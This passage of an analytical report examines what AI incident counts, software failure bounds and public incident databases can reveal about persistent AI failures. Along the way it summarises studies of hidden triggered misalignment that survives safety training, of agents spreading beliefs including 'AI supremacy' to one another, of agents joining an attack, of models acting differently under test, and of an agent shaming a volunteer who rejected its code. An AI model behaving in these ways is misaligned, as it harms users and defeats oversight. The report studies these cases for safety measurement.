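This is zero when λ = 1/t, which is where the contribution is greatest. Substituting 1/t for λ gives a maximum of 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, so the expected failure rate from N faults is at most

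N/(et)

For a program that started with 100 faults and has run for 1,000 hours, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.037 failures an hour, which is one every 27 hours. The table shows the expected failure rate at 1,000 hours if all 100 faults had the same rate.

| Rate of each fault, per hour | Chance that a fault is still present | Expected failures per hour from all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
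| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.037 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0.009 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 0.001 |

Faults with high failure rates are almost certainly gone by hour 1,000, and those with low rates rarely cause failures. The worst case is a fault in between, with a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours.

A failure record is usually consistent with many sets of faults, but an estimate of the failure rate has to assume one of them. The bound holds for all of them because it assumes that every fault has the worst possible rate for that moment. Zhang's limit on how much of a sample could be decaying at a given rate works in a similar way. The bound is imprecise, since the true failure rate could be anywhere between zero and the bound. It also applies to the expected rate, so an individual program can do worse by chance, and it doesn't show when, or whether, anyone will find the remaining faults.

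The bound is often too high because real faults have widely varying rates, and only those with rates near 1/t contribute much at any one time. If the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the bound is about four times the expected failure rate. Their 2003 paper gives a tighter bound for log-normal rates, N/(2.507σt), where σ is the standard deviation of the rates' natural logarithms. With σ at 3, a typical value for complex software, the bound in the example falls from 0.037 to 0.013. But the analyst then has to know σ and trust that the rates are log-normal.

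### Where N comes from

Calculating either limit requires N, the number of faults at the start, which the failure record may not reveal. Programs A and B had almost identical records for the first 100 hours, though A started with 30 faults and B with 120. An engineer who assumed that B started with 30 would calculate a limit of 0.0011 failures an hour at hour 10,000, but the true expected rate would be 0.0037, more than three times as high. With the correct N of 120, the limit is 0.0044, which is above the true expected rate.

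Bishop and Bloomfield suggest estimating the number of faults, N, from other information, such as the number of lines of code, since longer programs tend to contain more faults. This requires experience with similar software. Even counting known faults can be difficult. Dunham and Lauterbach's team listed 20 faults in one radar program but later decided that three of the fixes were for faults that did not exist.

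### When the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that use is stable, that programmers correctly fix each fault after its first failure, and that removing one fault leaves the others' rates unchanged. Bishop and Bloomfield accept that real software often breaks these assumptions but argue that the bound can still be useful in the long run.

They consider a program with several separate modes of use. Suppose 100 faults are divided equally among ten modes and the program spends 100 hours in each. The limit within a mode is then 10/(2.718 × 100), or 0.037, the same as if the program had only one mode. But when the program first enters a new mode, it has spent no time there and the formula gives no limit. Failures may then rise sharply, as they might have done if the satellite program had gone from equatorial inputs to global ones. The long-run argument therefore applies only to kinds of use that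 have already occurred.

A bad repair can introduce a new fault, whose maximum failure rate depends on the time since that repair. If this happens at hour 900, the new fault could contribute up to 0.0037 failures an hour at hour 1,000, ten times the maximum for an original fault. By hour 10,000, its maximum is only 10% higher than an original fault's. Bishop and Bloomfield apply the same argument to faults that arrive with new features. A product that changes constantly, as many AI models do, may never go long enough between changes for the difference to become this small.

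Poor diagnosis has a more lasting effect. If a fault must cause d failures before programmers can fix it, the limit becomes Nd/(et). With d = 3, the example's limit rises from 0.037 to 0.11 failures an hour.

Bishop and Bloomfield do not separately analyse faults that affect one another, but Dunham and Lauterbach found some. They ran about 1.7 million inputs through versions of a radar program containing fault 7, fault 8 or both. The version with both faults failed on 5,021 inputs, and the version with only fault 7 failed on 1,607. The version with both faults had handled 1,595 of those 1,607 inputs correctly. Fixing fault 8 would therefore have reduced the total number of failures but created new ones on inputs that had already passed. The argument about bad repairs probably covers this case, with the clock restarting at the fix, but earlier successful tests would no longer be good evidence.

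### How the bound compares with real records

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several failure records. An experiment called PODS matched their assumptions most closely. It tested three programs together using a stable pattern of random inputs, and the programs had a total of 31 distinct faults. Most of the times between failures were at least as long as the bound predicted for the average. The one that fell far short came from a fault that a correction had introduced.

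Industrial records were less orderly. In two datasets collected by the software engineer John Musa, the average time between failures was sometimes shorter than the lower bound, perhaps because use kept changing. For a telephone switching system, the average was sometimes more than ten times the bound. It dropped again after long use, apparently because new switches with different configurations exposed new faults.

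In all of these checks, Bishop and Bloomfield based N on the number of faults already found. They used the known total for PODS and about one and a half times the known number for the others. The results are therefore some evidence that the bound works when N is roughly right, but they do not show that engineers can estimate N before a program goes into use.

Testing without failures gives another kind of limit, an upper limit on the failure rate, which does not require N. If a program's failure rate were 0.003 per hour, it would have only a 5% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing. So if it does, we can be 95% confident that its rate is lower. The limit applies only to the version tested, under the pattern of use in the test, and confirming very low rates would take impractically long. Miller calculates that 99% confidence in a rate below one failure per billion hours, roughly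 the standard for critical aircraft software, would take 525,000 years of testing without a failure.

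## Where AI failures resemble a persistent pathogen and where they do not

The number of AI incidents counted depends on the model's failure rate, how often people use the model, and how many failures go unnoticed. Someone counting incidents usually doesn't know the last two, whereas software engineers testing a program know how many inputs they have run and can check every output.

### A formula for AI incident counts

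Suppose a model has several failure modes. The expected number of recorded incidents in a week is

E₁f₁d₁r₁ + E₂f₂d₂r₂ + …

with one term for each failure mode. E is the number of exposures, or uses in which that failure could occur, and f is the probability that it occurs in one exposure. The detection probability d is the chance that someone notices the failure. The reporting probability r is the chance that whoever notices it tells the people keeping the count.

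Very different situations can produce the same total:

| Situation | Exposures per week | Failure probability | Share recorded (d × r) | Failures | Recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare failure, better recording | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Commoner failure, worse recording | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Commoner failure, unusual trigger | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
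| Ten very rare failure modes | 10 million for each | 1 in 1,000,000 for each | 10% | 100 | 10 |

The 10% can also arise in several ways. If people notice half of the failures and report a fifth of those, perfect monitoring would double the count. If they notice a fifth and report half of those, it would multiply the count by five.

Random variation in the counts doesn't help to separate the factors. If failures occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on its mean. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, start from the fact that if the number of events is Poisson with mean λ and each event has a chance p of being recorded, the recorded number is also Poisson, with mean λp. Every situation in the table therefore gives the same probability for each possible count, including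 a 12.5% chance of exactly ten. The assumption that every failure was recorded (p = 1) also always fits.

In *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) corrected tuberculosis counts from Brazil. They needed outside information about the reporting rate, and the World Health Organization had estimated that the country detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. An analyst of AI incidents would need a similar estimate.

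Analysts can also look for something that affects reporting but not failures, such as a new button for reporting bad answers. In simulations with 50 observations, Brennan and colleagues gave the analyst one variable that affected only the true rate and another that affected only reporting. The estimates were still too uncertain to show whether the second variable raised or lowered reporting. Real variables often affect both failures and reporting. For example, news coverage of a failure could change how people use a model and how readily they report problems.

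*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) shows that repeated reports of one incident can also reveal the reporting rate. Once the first report establishes that the incident exists, later ones show how readily people report it. If a broken streetlight draws two more reports in the ten days after the first, the rate is about 0.2 a day. This method could work for a chatbot's public posts, but probably not for private conversations, which usually have only one witness.

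The factors also change over time. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that incidents at Microsoft's generative AI services rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, compared with the GPT-3.5 period. It attributes the rise to the influx of users. Without usage figures, the counts can't show whether the services became more or less reliable. If use grew twentyfold, for example, incidents per use would have fallen by about half.

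### Persistent failures and latent ones

In the epidemic models, persistent pathogens usually keep causing infections, either directly or after reviving. Their closest AI counterpart is a rare failure mode that stays active. With ten million exposures a week, a failure rate of one in a million and 10% of failures recorded, such a failure mode adds about one incident a week to the record, or 50 a year. An analyst can't work out the exposures, failure rate and recording rate from that count alone, but can detect a persistent cause if the record is long enough.

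A latent failure mode adds nothing to the incident count because its E is effectively zero, so the count is consistent with any failure probability, even 100%. To represent such a failure mode, the waterborne model would need a dormant germ that cannot infect anyone and never revives (π₂ and δ₂ both zero). The number of these germs in the water would not affect the case counts.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, created failure modes of this kind. In one experiment, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They asked it eight general questions, 100 times each, and got no misaligned (broadly harmful or malicious) answers. But when they changed the road trip in "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

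In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 25% when they told it to answer in a Python code template.

Whether a failure mode is latent depends on how people use the model. Suppose the model trained on recipes gets no questions about the sea until a fishing app adopts it and sends it 10,000 a week, each as risky as the one about the fishing trip. The model would then produce about 870 misaligned answers a week even though it hadn't changed, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier counts.

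Incident counts also do not include failures that nobody notices or reports. Someone who reviewed enough conversations could find those failures, but not a latent failure mode, which produces no failures while it is latent.

### Most failures do not spread

A person with measles can infect others, but a chatbot that invents a court case for one user does not cause another copy to invent one for someone else. AI counts are simpler in this respect because there is no R0 and no susceptible population to run out. The expected count falls only if one of the factors in the formula falls.

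Most AI incidents lead to no later ones, so their counts reveal less about how a risk fades than infection counts did in the waterborne model. A count may also rise simply because more people are using the AI model.

Some AI agents, which can take actions such as running code and sending messages, are exceptions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief to spread by direct message. They counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread better. A brief warning in the agents' instructions prevented almost all infections. The researchers consider the risk real but currently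 limited.

In the experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents infected in the first 15 time steps went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others each, depending on the model. That average then fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out, as in the SIR model.

An agent's behavior in normal use may be a poor predictor of its behavior after contact with a misbehaving agent. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave agents a record of harmful work in progress and told them to continue it. Across four model set-ups, agents took harmful actions in 40% to 95% of these tests, compared with 0% to 5% of normal tasks. The experiment tested only this one step and did not show a self-sustaining outbreak.

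Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in 2026 about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had set to work independently, found a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on another company. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents may have told each other about the board, or may have found it separately because they had similar inputs. We can't tell which happened from the number of agents involved.

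### Repairs and changes in use replace natural decay

A flaw in a model stays until someone changes the model, whereas bacteria in a jar of seawater die on their own. The flaw's failures continue until someone removes it or blocks it with a filter, or until people stop triggering it.

Chen and colleagues examined how serious incidents in Microsoft's services ended, using records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers improvised a fix in 22.4% of cases, reversed a recent change in 15.2% and corrected code in 7.6%. Another 19.7% ended without intervention, for example because the software automatically retried failed requests. Most incidents involved poor performance or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output, so these percentages may not apply to failures in a model's behaviour.

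Repairs tend to make incident counts drop suddenly instead of declining smoothly. Suppose one failure mode causes 90 recorded incidents a week and another causes ten, and in week 4 a patch removes the first. The count falls from 100 to ten and stays there. An exponential curve fitted to weeks 3 and 4 would forecast one incident in week 5 and almost none afterwards.

But a patch with a known date can be more informative than natural decay. If use and reporting stay the same, the drop of 90 measures the part the patch removed, so there is no need to estimate two decay rates. Many small repairs can still add up to a smooth decline, as they often do in software records.

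A repair can also make a failure mode latent without removing it. Microsoft's engineers sometimes advised customers to change their prompts, which reduces exposures but leaves the model unchanged. Dubiński and colleagues tested a more thorough repair by training models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but prompts that resembled the coding data still produced misaligned answers. An incident count could fall to zero after such a repair, just as it would if the flaw were gone.

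### Copies of a model share its flaws

An epidemic takes time to spread through a population, but one change to an AI system can affect all its users at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives two examples. An update on April 25, 2025, made GPT-4o excessively flattering. In May 2025, a changed instruction led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

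Copies of a model also tend to fail on the same inputs. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, had pairs of agents work on tasks in sequence. When both agents were copies of one model, both failed on 36.3% of tasks, against the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. On 90% of the tasks where either failed, both did. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the correlation between their failures, but choosing that model from another company made no clear further difference.

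Different models share some flaws too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, although some answers may have leaked into the training data.

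Even these pairwise correlations can understate how often many models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the number predicted by a statistical model fitted to their correlations.

A flaw shared by many copies of a model causes clusters of incidents when the copies meet the same trigger at about the same time, perhaps because a prompt has become popular. If every user brings a different input, the incidents don't cluster. When independent incidents average ten a week, the weekly count typically differs from that average by about three. If they instead arrive in independent batches of ten, the count typically differs by about ten, and more than a third of weeks have no incidents. An analyst would then need about ten times as many weeks to estimate the average equally well.

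It is also unclear whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many, a question that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved. If a faulty update causes a thousand bad answers, one record-keeper might enter one incident and another might enter a thousand. Neither count measures how many failure modes the model has.

### New versions restart the series

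In the earlier example with two sources, the slow one became visible only around week 8. If a new version of the model had arrived in week 6, the analyst would have seen only the steep fall.

Each model version has a different mix of failures. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a change on a question as reliable if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. In every comparison across three upgrade paths and three benchmarks, the newer model did reliably better on 6.7% to 17.0% of questions and reliably worse on 4.4% to 15.0%.

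GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 1.4 points higher on average than GPT-5.5 on a knowledge test, but it did reliably better on 7.6% of the questions and reliably worse on 4.4%. A steady incident count could similarly hide new failures replacing old ones, although benchmark questions aren't incidents.

The measured effect of an upgrade also depends on what counts as a failure. On a test of following instructions, the same upgrade lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when Xu and Wu ignored small formatting differences.

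Analysts can start a separate series for each version if they know when the model changed, but providers can update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An analyst who combined both months in one series could mistake such a change for a failure mode fading or growing.

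### Suspected tests, and the advantage of reruns

Measuring the failure probability f directly would separate it from the reporting rate, as laboratory experiments did for decay rates. But unlike bacteria, a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), models that follow different policies can behave identically on test inputs. A failure mode could therefore be active in ordinary use but latent during testing, and the measured f would be too low.

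On the other hand, researchers can copy a model and rerun it as often as they can afford, whereas epidemiologists cannot restart an outbreak with the same people and a different germ. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to do nearly this with AI. Developers take a sample of recent conversations with their current model, have a new model write the next response in each, and count the failures to predict how often it will fail after release. If they release the new model, they measure its failures in real use and compare them with the prediction.

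Reruns could reveal the failure rate behind the example of ten recorded incidents from ten million uses. Suppose the developer reruns 100,000 representative conversations and reviewers catch every failure. They would expect one failure if the rate is 1 in 100,000 and ten if it is 1 in 10,000, and chance would rarely make the two cases look alike. At the higher rate, ten million uses would have caused about 1,000 failures, so the ten recorded incidents would be only 1% of them.

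This works only for failures that the reviewers recognise and that the sampled conversations can trigger. Rerunning ordinary conversations would not find the recipe model's flaw if none of them mentioned the sea. Researchers can also change the conversations, as Dubiński and colleagues did with the fishing trip, but they must guess which changes to try.

### Which conclusions still apply

Results that depend only on adding and multiplying causes also apply to AI incidents, but most results that depend on contagion or steady natural decay do not.

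| Conclusion from the earlier sections | Does it apply to AI incident counts? |
| --- | --- |
| Counts alone cannot separate the true rate from the reporting rate | Yes, however the failures arise |
| A steep fall can hide a lasting cause | Yes, even if a patch caused the fall |
| A cause that produces very few cases is hard to detect | Yes, and clustered incidents make it harder |
| Late counts can reveal a persistent cause | Yes for a rare but active failure mode, if the version, use and reporting stay the same; no for a latent one |
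| The shape of the curve can reveal decay rates | Rarely, because most declines come from repairs or changes in use |
| Counts can show how many new cases each case causes | Only for failures that pass between agents |
| A separate measurement can supply what counts leave out | Yes, and reruns can make it easier, unless the model behaves differently in tests |

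## What public AI incident records can show

Researchers outside AI companies mostly study AI incidents through three public databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers other automated systems. The entries are useful evidence that particular failures happened, but the totals are much weaker evidence of whether a failure mode has persisted, partly because one entry can represent anything from a single injury to thousands of conversations.

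### How a news story becomes an entry

People send news articles, court filings and social media posts to the AIID, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit stories they happen to come across.

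*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as a specific event in which an AI system helped cause actual harm or a near miss. A fake legal citation counts if a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if someone catches it in a draft. A robot that moves dangerously counts if a worker has to cut the power, but usually not if its own safeguard stops it. A failure mode can therefore stay active for years without producing an entry, as long as something catches its failures in time.

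The OECD's process is largely automated. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news.

Like the AIID, AIAAIC reviews submissions from anyone before publishing them, but *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that AIAAIC also accepts controversies about AI. AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires a "sudden" event. AIAAIC may therefore record gradual harm only if it becomes a controversy.

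The table lists counts from these sources, the latest total on the OECD website, and the number of AIAAIC entries in a dataset that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analyses.

| Database | What can enter | Who decides | Entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIID | Harm and near harm | Human editors | 657 in May 2024; 1,460 around May 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | Human reviewers | 905 in May 2024; 1,478 in the 2026 dataset |
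| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards | AI models | 14,530 around May 2026; about 19,660 on December 5, 2026 |

### Duplicates, bundles and dates

AIID editors add a lawsuit over an incident to the incident's existing entry. They usually treat an ongoing episode as one incident and date it to the first known harm. So a hiring tool that wrongly rejected applicants for five years could appear as a single entry in its first year, with no sign that the problem lasted.

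The OECD monitor can have the opposite problem, counting one incident several times. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. An AI model checks new events against similar existing ones, but some duplicates get through. A single death could therefore produce one entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third when the company settles, which would make one past failure look persistent on a chart.

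Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for U.S. cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in those entries, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated cases covered by those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

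Depending on the row, the problem grew threefold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or at least 5,000-fold. Nearly all of the 5,000-fold increase comes from two AIID entries that each describe a broad pattern. One covers a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Three of the twelve AIID entries for 2025 report safety tests, in which no user was at risk.

Better editing would not remove all of these problems. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm is unavoidable.

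### What moves the totals

The AIID grew by roughly 100 entries a quarter from May 2024 to about May 2026. It added 109 from February to April 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026). AI use grew quickly over the same period, so the steady pace could mean that AI became safer per use. It could also reflect how many stories a small team can process. Atherton and McGregor list editor capacity among the things that limit coverage.

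The record also depends on what the editors look for. Some of those 109 entries describe older events, which an editor found by searching news from Southeastern Europe. The AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for May to July includes a cluster from Kosovo, found after the editor looked closely at local coverage of an election. The editor warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

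Late entries can also create a false decline. Suppose 100 incidents happen every quarter and editors eventually record them all, but have so far recorded only 60 from the latest quarter. A chart by incident date would show a 40% drop.

The OECD monitor grew by more than 5,000 entries between about May and December 2026. The OECD says incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could fall because AI is causing fewer problems, or because journalists are writing more about AI products and companies. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, but a theme can lose share while its incidents become more common. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been reprocessing older entries, so a jump around that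 date might not reflect a change in AI.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the AIID. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for persistent failures. Chatbots inventing court cases, for example, may stop being news after many instances, so entries about them could dwindle because the failure has persisted.

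### More entries, but fewer failures per use

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated what was happening behind the self-harm entries by combining survey and usage data with OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT's responses. They assumed that other chatbots behaved similarly.

| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
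| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the rate of bad responses per conversation fell by nearly half, but their number rose by about two thirds because use had tripled. The failure mode was persistent even though its rate fell. Both databases recorded an increase, but neither could have shown the falling rate.

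The absolute numbers are probably too high because OpenAI's figures came from especially challenging conversations. The direction of change is also uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues assigned rough margins of error to their four main estimates and simulated the result. In 59% of simulations, use rose and failures per use fell. In 10%, use and failures per use both rose or held steady. The other 32% were too unclear to classify.

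Comparing annual totals also makes it hard to see sudden improvements within a year and the smaller problem that remains after them. The researchers assumed, for example, that the share of bad responses stayed at 60% until July 2025 and then fell in steps to 8% by October, as OpenAI replaced its default model.

### What researchers record about each failure

Two recent studies labeled large numbers of incident records by hand or with AI models. The labels are useful for describing harm but too broad to show whether the same flaw keeps recurring.

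*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged records from all three databases into 9,001 incidents, dating from January 2016 to early September 2026. An AI model assigned each incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (Cohen's kappa was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

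They then checked whether companies had warned investors about these types of risk in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company disclosed the relevant type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

The gaps were largest for diffuse harms. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but filings by Google's parent company listed no matching risk.

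Company filings can't supply much of what the databases lack. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, and only 23 incidents led to a change in a risk warning that referred to the specific technology, product or harm. The study also excludes companies that had no SEC filings, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Google's parent, Alphabet.

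In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or created a credible risk of harm. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor. For each incident, they recorded one harm to individuals, one harm to a wider population, and one primary failure mode, meaning the failure closest to the harm.

In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a reliability failure. They noted that nobody had checked the alarm before the police responded, but did not include this second failure in their totals.

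Across the whole dataset, harm occurred more often alongside misuse, weak governance and deployment problems than alongside defects in the model. Jiao and colleagues call this result provisional because two coders often disagreed about the failure mode. The coders' agreement score on a sample of 150 incidents was 0.67, conventionally the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

The records' categories are also much broader than a single failure mode. Fifty entries under "reliability failure" could all come from one flaw or from fifty different ones.

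Both studies rely on databases that overrepresent dramatic events. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that media-based records miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Jiao and colleagues list reporting bias and missing technical details among the main threats to their findings. One of their cases is a fourteen-year-old who formed a relationship with a chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. They point out that every message in such a relationship can look safe on its own. The case would probably not have been recorded if the dependence had ended in loneliness instead of death.

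Mengesha and colleagues give an example that is even less likely to appear in public incident records. A credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English. Nobody has the money to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

### Searching posts instead of news

Many AI failures are too minor or technical for the news but interesting enough for a user to post online. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for evidence of AI systems pursuing hidden aims, which they call scheming. They searched the social network X for posts with screenshots or links to shared conversations.

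Their count is broader than the title suggests. It includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an AI system that acts against its user's wishes without hiding it. The search proceeded in four steps:

| Step | Number remaining |
| --- | --- |
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that an AI model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
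| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 meant the post contained clear evidence and that scheming-related behaviour was more plausible than an ordinary error, though the evidence might be partial or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a popular software library.

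Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month of the search, which began on October 12, 2025, to 319 in the last, which ended on March 12, 2026. Over the same period, flagged posts rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints doesn't explain the rise in incidents.

A large increase in use might explain the rise in reports. The two comparisons measure how much people were posting, not how many tasks they gave AI agents. Users might also have become better at recognising and documenting the behaviour.

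The method for removing duplicates could also hide persistent causes. To avoid counting a viral story many times, Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged similar reports that involved the same product and the same type of action within 60 days. This could merge two users' separate experiences of one failure mode, which are the repeats that would show persistence. The researchers acknowledge that they may have merged some distinct incidents and missed some duplicates.

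The search avoids some of the bias toward newsworthy harm, but it depends on users noticing a problem and posting about it on one website, so it can't find behaviour that an AI system hid from its user.

### One lasting flaw or a series of new ones?

Suppose a company's chatbot appears in ten new incident records every month for a year. One flaw may have survived every update, or each update may have fixed the previous flaw and introduced another. The monthly count would be the same in both cases, but the company would need to respond differently, perhaps by reconsidering its basic training method in the first case and testing updates more thoroughly in the second.

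A rise or fall is just as ambiguous, since use and reporting can change along with the flaws themselves. Separating these possibilities would require more information about each incident:

| Information needed | What it would show | What public databases usually have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact model version | Whether a failure survived an update | Often only a product name |
| Exposure | Whether failures became more common per use | Nothing |
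| Technical cause | Whether similar failures share a flaw | What the sources report |
| Links between repeats | Whether a known failure has returned | Partial links in the AIID |
| Start and end of harm | How long the failure lasted | Often one date |

Even the date of an incident is often uncertain. Of the 1,901 incidents Allmendinger and colleagues studied, 865 had no reported date for when the harm began, so the researchers used the date in the database instead. Jiao and colleagues could study trends only by year because their AIID and AIAAIC records included no more precise dates, and annual data can't reveal a cause that fades within weeks.

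The AIID's nearest equivalent to a record of repeats is the "variant". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* introduced this category because some AI systems produce many similar incidents. A variant must involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harm. If nobody knows which system was involved in one event, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to use a looser link. They also warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. A series of variants is therefore a reason to suspect a persistent flaw, but it doesn't prove that the flaw survived each update.

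### Estimating missing incidents from overlap

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. Researchers can also use this method, called capture–recapture, to compare two lists of incidents.

For example, suppose database A has 1,000 incidents, database B has 800, and 400 appear in both. A contains half of B's incidents. If B is a fair sample, A should contain about half of all incidents, so the total is about 2,000. The two databases together contain 1,400 different incidents, which leaves about 600 missing from both. The general formula is

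estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both

The formula assumes that both databases cover the same set of events and that the analyst matches their entries correctly. It also assumes that an incident's presence in one database does not make its presence in the other more or less likely, and that no incidents are easier than others for both databases to find.

AI incident databases violate these assumptions badly. They define incidents differently, which makes it difficult to match their records, and Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same sources. Suppose there are 10,000 incidents, but only 1,000 are newsworthy, and each of two databases independently finds 60% of the newsworthy ones and none of the others. Each then has 600 incidents, with 360 in common, and the formula gives a total of 600 × 600 / 360 = 1,000, which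 leaves out the 9,000 incidents that weren't newsworthy.

Failing to match records of the same incident raises the estimate. If the analyst recognised only 180 of the 360 shared incidents, the estimated total would double to 2,000. A third database would help detect some kinds of dependence between the databases, but not incidents that none of them could record.

No one seems to have made a capture–recapture estimate for the public AI incident databases, although Allmendinger and colleagues' merged records could provide the overlap it needs. The closest work, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), applies the method to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions and sets out six conditions for doing so, but all of its data is synthetic. Logs may suit the method better than news databases because engineers can choose what each log records and make the logs more independent of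 each other.

### What companies must report

Mandatory reports could supply some of the missing information, but in December 2026 the duties to make them are narrow.

| Law | Who must report | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
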